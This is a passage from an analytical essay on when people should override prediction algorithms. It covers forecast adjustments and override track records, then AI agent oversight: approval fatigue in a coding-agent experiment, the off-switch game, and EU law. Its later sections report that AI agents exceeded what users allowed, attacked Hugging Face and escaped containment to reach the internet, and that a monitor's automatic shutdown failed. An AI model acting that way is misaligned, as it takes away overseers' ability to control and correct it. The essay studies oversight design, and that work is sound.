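*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that only they have, instead of the usual question, "What is your forecast?" The paper proves, for simplified models, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's answers contain random error.

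A simple version shows why. Suppose sales will be A + P, where A is the part the algorithm can predict and P is the effect of something only the planner knows. A planner who gives a complete forecast has to judge both parts, so she reports

A + P + u + v,

where u is her error about the facts the algorithm already has and v is her error about the missing one. After subtracting A, the algorithm is left with P + u + v. If she gives only the adjustment, it gets P + v, and her mistakes about the rest never enter the calculation.

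The algorithm can then weight the planner's answer. If the three terms are independent and average zero, the best weight is var(P) divided by the variance of the answer. If the standard deviations are 15 for P, 20 for u and 10 for v, the weight is 0.31 for a complete forecast and 0.69 for an adjustment. The algorithm's typical error is 15 without the planner, 12.5 with her complete forecast and 8.3 with her adjustment.

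These figures are made up, and real people may find it hard to separate their own knowledge from the information the software uses. None of the four British companies quantified its pieces of market information separately, so planners could easily count the same promotion twice. The spare-parts merchants who changed the inputs to an inventory algorithm raised profits, which fits the theory, but that experiment did not compare the two questions.

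The theory suggests that this method is of limited use in a crisis. Software can estimate the effect of a promotion from records of earlier promotions. It has no such records for a first lockdown, so a person must estimate the lockdown's effect as well as report it, as the Federal Reserve's economists had to in 2020.

### Sending people the right cases

Many organisations send people only the cases where their algorithm's prediction is uncertain, but the reviewers may not know any more about those cases. The car lender's underwriters, for example, did worst on risky and complex loans.

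In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah look for cases where experts add information. They group cases that an algorithm can't tell apart and check whether the expert's judgement still predicts the outcome within each group. If it does, the expert must be using information the algorithm lacks, so their judgement is worth including for that group.

For example, suppose 200 patients look identical to an algorithm, which gives each a 30% chance of having a disease. A doctor thinks 100 of them have it and 100 don't. If 45 of the first group and 15 of the second turn out to have it, her opinion adds information the algorithm lacks. If 30 in each group have it, her opinion adds nothing for these patients. The test needs outcomes for all 200, so selective labels would make it harder to run in a court or a bank.

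Both ways of choosing cases could fail under stress, although this too is inference. In 2020, a borrower who had lost her job could look the same to a credit model as a safe one, so the model would not refer her to a person. The faulty Allegheny scores came from zeros that looked like a clean family history. A shock may also produce far more referrals than usual when reviewers are scarce, as they were at lenders in 2020. If a rule that normally refers 10% of cases suddenly refers 40%, the same reviewers have a quarter of the usual time for each case.

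### Telling skill from luck

An organisation could also give discretion only to people whose past overrides have been good. If a decision is yes-or-no and both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are right, so the organisation would need to check that a person's record is clearly better than 50%.

After n overrides, luck alone can move a break-even person's share of correct overrides by 0.98/√n in either direction, using the usual 95% margin. That is about 20 percentage points after 25 overrides and 10 after 100, so someone who got 17 out of 25 right may just have been lucky. The table shows how many overrides it takes to have an 80% chance of recognising a person who is better than break-even.

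| True share of overrides that are right | Overrides needed | Cases needed if she overrides 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | about 780 | about 5,200 |
| 60% | about 190 | about 1,300 |
| 70% | about 47 | about 310 |

The bail judges, whose skill differed widely, had only about 51 lenient overrides each with visible outcomes, so a simple count would reliably identify only the very good judges. A planner who changes 100 forecasts a month builds up a record much faster. But if 30 of those changes concern the same promotion, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and her manager will learn much less from them than from 30 separate judgements.

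Some planners will also pass by luck. Among 100 who exactly break even, two or three can be expected to look significantly better than break-even. A cautious company would check the planners who pass again on new cases before giving them more freedom.

This calculation shows what such a rule would need, but it is not evidence from a trial of one. A lender may wait a year to learn which loans defaulted, so in a crisis the rule would have to rely on records from calmer times. Those records can't establish whether people who override well in ordinary conditions also do so in a shock, which is the most important thing to find out.

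### Practice and feedback

Unlike ordinary records, training with simulated failures lets the trainer measure both h and f, because she knows which recommendations are wrong. The measurements will still be rough, since a doctor who catches 60% of errors in the long run could score from about 46% to 74% on 50 wrong recommendations. Trainees who expect failures will probably also check harder than they would at work, which would make both rates too high.

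Simulators can reproduce time pressure and faults safely, and regulators now require 737 MAX pilots to practise in them, but that requirement doesn't show that the practice works. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases beforehand. This is a reason not to rely on classroom training alone, though rehearsing a failure in a simulator is quite different from classroom training.

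Evidence that help during the task works is also limited. *Guided Judgement for Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Sales Promotions* found that guidance from forecasting software had a significant benefit only in the most complex tasks. Complex tasks aren't necessarily stressful, so the result doesn't show that guidance would help in an emergency.

In Dietvorst's third experiment, feedback may have made people more modest about their own forecasting. Among participants who had adjusted the model's forecasts in the first round and then seen their results, 30% let the model decide everything in the second round, compared with 12% of those who had only watched the model at work and received no feedback on their own forecasting. The two groups also had different amounts of control in the first round, so feedback may not fully explain the difference. About half of the first group still chose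 to keep making changes.

To learn from an override, a person needs to see what the algorithm would have achieved without it. The forecasting systems at the four British companies gave planners no reliable comparison, and none of the companies reviewed why changes had gone in the wrong direction. But even good feedback describes past conditions, so a planner who learned in 2019 that her large upward changes usually failed might well have hesitated to make the one needed in March 2020.

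## Stopping and correcting advanced AI systems

Most override rules that researchers have tested give a person at least several seconds for each decision, on a subject she understands. Both conditions are harder to meet with AI agents. An *agent* is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and checking the results. It may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon, including some its user couldn't have worked out herself. Programmers were among the first large groups to supervise agents, so their experience is a good place to start.

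### How programmers supervise coding agents

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Doctors who receive drug alerts and programmers who are asked to approve software's actions both learn from experience that most interruptions are unimportant. The resulting alert fatigue makes doctors override the software too much, because dismissing an alert is an override, but it makes programmers override too little, because clicking "approve" lets the software go ahead.

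Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be perfectly sensible, since most commands are harmless. To find out, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, although nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. An automated check, or *classifier*, judged the same commands. Its results and the testers' overlapped as follows:

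| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Combining the two would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

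Suppose a programmer answers 200 requests a day, 250 days a year, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. She would face 50 dangerous commands a year. At the testers' rate, she would stop about seven of them, while the classifier would stop about 44.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Doctors similarly become less likely to accept reminders as they receive more of them, but in this experiment the researchers knew which commands should be refused. However, if the dangerous command did not appear at a random point, the testers who had answered 50 requests before seeing it may have been those who clicked fastest.

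The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to make the default. The result is strong evidence that the classifier has a higher h, but Anthropic did not report f, the rate at which the classifier blocked harmless commands, for this experiment.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, and a language model graded the harm.

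Many users give up in advance the chance to stop an AI system's actions. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the program not to ask again about a type of command. An earlier Anthropic study, which The Decoder summarised, found that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed about 750 sessions.

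Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may be a better use of their attention, but they may also interrupt more because people who no longer get permission requests can object only by interrupting. The interruption rate doesn't measure whether the interruptions helped.

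Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans come up less often, and judging one depends on what the user wants, which the agent can only guess at. Judging a command depends more on technical knowledge, which the agent may have more of. A rejected plan wasn't necessarily a bad one, but people overseeing very capable systems will probably judge aims and acceptable risks better than methods.

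The new default still requires people to step back in at a difficult moment. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. By then the user may have paid no attention for an hour, as Bainbridge warned could happen in automated plants.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a machine would have reason to leave a person able to switch it off. The machine is designed to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches it off. The model assigns a value of 0 to the machine being off.

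If the person always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. She will allow the action when it is good for her and stop it when it is bad, so her choice gives the machine information it lacked.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting unchecked is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

A perfect overseer blocks the bad case and raises the value to 0.7 × 10 = 7. An overseer who errs with probability p, whichever case she faces, gives

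0.7 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.3 × 20 × p = 7 − 13p.

Oversight therefore pays until p reaches 6/13, or about 0.46. Somebody who flips a coin does slightly worse than no overseer at all.

Real overseers don't make both kinds of mistake equally often. Using separate rates in the earlier condition for a useful override, with e = 0.3, B = 20 and C = 10, the gain over letting the system act unchecked is 6h − 7f. An inattentive overseer who rarely stops anything can still help a little. The gain is about 0.6 out of a possible 6 if h is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, and f is 3%, the share of ordinary requests that users reject. It falls to about 0.1 if h is 5%, the late-session figure.

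Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general result. If the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she goes against the machine's best guess. Waiting for the person's decision is worthwhile when the machine is very uncertain and her choices depend on the action's value, but it is a mistake when the machine is nearly sure and her choices are close to random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

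The paper assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. Someone who doesn't read a command can't know to take extra care when it is dangerous, so a constant error rate may describe a tired overseer better.

Pressure on the overseer makes such errors more likely, as the timers did in the experiment with alien patients. A change in the world instead alters the chance that the action is bad. The table shows how accurate the overseer has to be in several made-up situations where the good outcome is always worth +10.

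| Situation | Chance and value of the bad outcome | Best value without an overseer | With a perfect overseer | Oversight pays if p is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 30%, −20 | 1 | 7 | 0.46 |
| Very reliable machine | 1%, −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| Very reliable machine, disastrous failures | 1%, −500 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 0.34 |
| World has changed, machine knows and would switch itself off | 50%, −20 | 0 | 5 | 0.33 |
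| World has changed, machine doesn't know and would act | 50%, −20 | −5 | 5 | 0.67 |

The overseer of a very reliable machine has to be almost perfect to be worth consulting, unless the machine's rare failures are disastrous. When the machine hasn't detected a change, even a person who is wrong 60% of the time helps somewhat, because the machine would otherwise keep taking actions that lose 5 on average. The strongest case for keeping the right to stop very capable AI therefore comes from disastrous failures and undetected changes, and everyday errors add little to it.

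The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It has no penalty for waiting. If each check carries a penalty of 2, because the user has to interrupt her work, the limit on p in the original example falls from 0.46 to 0.31. The model also involves only one decision, which the person sees before anything happens, and she knows whether the result would be good for her. An overseer of a system that knows more than she does may know exactly what she wants and still be unable to tell whether the action will achieve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person's choice is the machine's only source of information in the model. If the machine had other sources, its incentive to wait could weaken.

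A designer can't fix this by making the machine extremely uncertain, because it would then ask about everything and achieve little. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls for a fine balance between the machine's uncertainty and the human's irrationality. Experience with coding agents suggests that this balance is even harder to find than the paper's model implies. Frequent questions tire the person, so each extra question may make their answers to the others less reliable.

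### How OpenAI stopped its own models in 2026

OpenAI described three occasions in 2026 when it paused work on its own models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) covers the first, when the company withdrew staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It did so because the model had repeatedly gone beyond what users allowed. Approving each action separately was not enough, because a series of acceptable-looking steps could lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

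Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that reviews whole sessions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

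The second pause followed a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results, on the newest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers.

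OpenAI also set a deadline for responding to alarms. Fortune (2026) reported that monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) also reports the delay. If the August deadline covered this run, staff should have stopped it about two hours earlier. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most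 capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the changes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the system now automatically pauses work if a research model reaches the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. This central system is also meant to stop output if it fails.

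Thirty-five seconds is much shorter than two and a half hours, but the two figures measure different things. The new one covers only the time to carry out a decision, and an agent can also do damage while people detect the problem and decide what to do. If most of September's delay came from people assuming that the automatic shutdown had worked, a faster switch would have saved little time, while a display showing that the run was still active would have saved a lot. Operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when they took a light showing that a signal had been sent as proof that a valve had closed.

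A thousand copies of an agent that each take one action a second would take 35,000 actions in the 35 seconds before the halt. Human stop rights can limit the damage from such a system, but preventing the first harmful action requires automatic checks and limits on what the agent can access.

### What the law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other features, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

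These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 would not have covered OpenAI's September incident.

American politicians have responded to such incidents more directly. Stan reports that lawmakers are pushing for AI kill switches. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. EconoTimes reports that the state wants a court to order safeguards.

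Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies assume abilities that people lack. He surveyed 41 policies and compared what they required of overseers with research on how people use algorithms. The research showed that people often failed to spot bad advice, and overruled good advice. Green concludes that the policies can do harm as well as fail, because they make flawed algorithms look safe and shift the blame for errors to the human overseer. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm.

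One reply is that people sometimes do have these abilities. The Wisconsin judge improved on the pretrial tool's recommendations, Costello's lenders improved on their model for obscure private firms, and the Allegheny hotline staff apparently corrected many miscalculated scores. These people had information the algorithm lacked, or another way to check its output. Their success fits Green's proposal because it shows that the value of oversight depends on details that somebody has to test.

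Defenders of Article 14 can also reply that stopping a system takes less knowledge than replacing its decision with a better one, and that much of the evidence against overseers concerns detailed judgements about individual cases. This reply is only partly convincing, because most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command when all they had to do was refuse it. It is more convincing for halting a whole system after visible trouble, as OpenAI eventually did.

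Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. A person who is denied a loan may want someone to listen to her and answer for the decision, even if that someone makes no fewer mistakes than the model. That is a good reason to involve a human, but it doesn't ensure safety. A law that relies on overseers to prevent harm should require evidence that they can. Anthropic's experiment is close to the kind of test Green has in mind, although an independent body should run it and report mistaken refusals too.

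### Design choices for override rights

Organisations should grant the right to stop an AI agent separately from the right to substitute another decision for the agent's. Many people can safely have the right to pause an agent, but only those who understand the task should be able to redirect it. People should be able to pause an agent without first proposing an alternative. The Lion Air crew who landed safely, for example, cut the power to the tail without knowing that MCAS existed. Support for separating the two rights is moderate. The reasoning is sound and some accidents fit it, but no experiment has given the two rights to similar people and compared the results. A badly used stop right can also do harm, as when car-parts buyers blocked the removal of poor sellers.

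They should also set triggers beforehand, so that certain events stop an agent unless someone can quickly show the alarm is false. There is fairly strong evidence that people miss dangerous actions when they have to judge hundreds of requests one by one, and that their judgement can suffer after a shocking event. A written trigger may also make a stop easier to defend, much as official recommendations seem to have protected Kentucky judges from blame. But the evidence that triggers work better in a real emergency is weak, and the trigger failed in OpenAI's September incident. No list of triggers will cover every exceptional case, so people still need the right to stop an agent for a reason nobody foresaw.

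Being able to stop a system is of little use if stopping leaves it in an unsafe state. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power to the tail as instructed, but the tail was already in a dangerous position that they couldn't correct by hand. Software has the same problem. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI warns that an action may be complete before monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo the action. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases could leave half of them in each.

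Designers can reduce this risk by saving copies, dividing work into reversible steps and requiring a separate check before any irreversible step. Evidence from accidents and simple logic both strongly support the need for a safe stopped state. There has been little testing of which of these methods works best for AI agents.

Lenders in 2020 had too few underwriters to take over from their models, and pilots rarely practise the harder collision-avoidance instructions. Both problems are reasons to keep trained reserve staff who regularly do some of the work without the agent. An organisation could also replace reviewers before they answer 50 requests, because Anthropic's testers were performing so poorly by that point. The evidence moderately supports keeping people in reserve, but only weakly supports any particular kind of practice or rotation.

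An override rate alone can't show whether the overrides helped. That depends on what would have happened without them. A court can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done after release, but a developer can often restart a stopped AI agent in an isolated copy of its environment and see what it does. This greatly reduces the selective labels problem but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI notes that the agent may act differently the second time and that the company's copies of the original conditions are imperfect.

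Organisations can also measure h directly by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did. There is strong support for using such scores to find out whether oversight works. The evidence that scores make people better at oversight is weaker, because forecasters kept making harmful adjustments even while a display showed them the losses.

Conditions for restarting have the weakest support, because hardly anyone has compared them. OpenAI required tested fixes and further attempts to break its safeguards before it resumed work in October, and it decided to retrain the model involved from scratch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

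The main argument for writing the conditions for restarting before a stop is what happens without them. Judges' caution after a shocking case wore off within four shifts for no apparent reason, and a planner's correction can stay in place after the software has caught up. Even a deliberate restart can come too early. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. People who don't depend on the project's progress should probably help decide when it resumes, though this too is untested.

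### When stopping does the harm

The off-switch game assigns a value of 0 to stopping the machine, but in practice stopping can be the dangerous choice. The operators at Three Mile Island stopped a pump that was keeping the reactor safe. The hard-to-bypass warfarin alert delayed urgent treatment for four patients, and the online lenders that stopped lending in March 2020 turned away sound businesses along with weak ones.

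In the earlier example, suppose that stopping the agent does 5 units of harm, perhaps because people depend on a service it runs. A perfect overseer now achieves 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 instead of 7. An overseer who errs with probability p achieves 5.5 − 15p, so oversight improves the outcome only if p is below 0.3. If stopping does 20 units of harm, as much as the bad action, even a perfect overseer does not improve the outcome.

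False alarms make the problem worse when real danger is rare. Suppose a monitor reviews 100,000 sessions, of which ten are dangerous. If it catches nine of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will stop about 1,000 harmless sessions, or more than 100 for each dangerous one it catches. Letting users resume a paused session, as OpenAI does for its staff, makes each false alarm less disruptive. But each pause then becomes another request for approval, and people who have approved 100 of them without harm will probably approve the next one even when the danger is real. A second person could decide on the most serious alarms, though this would lengthen the delay.

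How readily a system is stopped should therefore depend on what it is doing. Pausing a training run uses time and computing power, but usually nobody outside the company depends on its output that day, so a stopping system like Control Room can reasonably stop everything when it breaks down itself. The same rule could be disastrous for an agent that manages a hospital's drug orders, because a fault in the stopping system would cut off a service patients need. Staff would need a simpler way to keep orders moving, and enough practice with it to take over before the agent stops.
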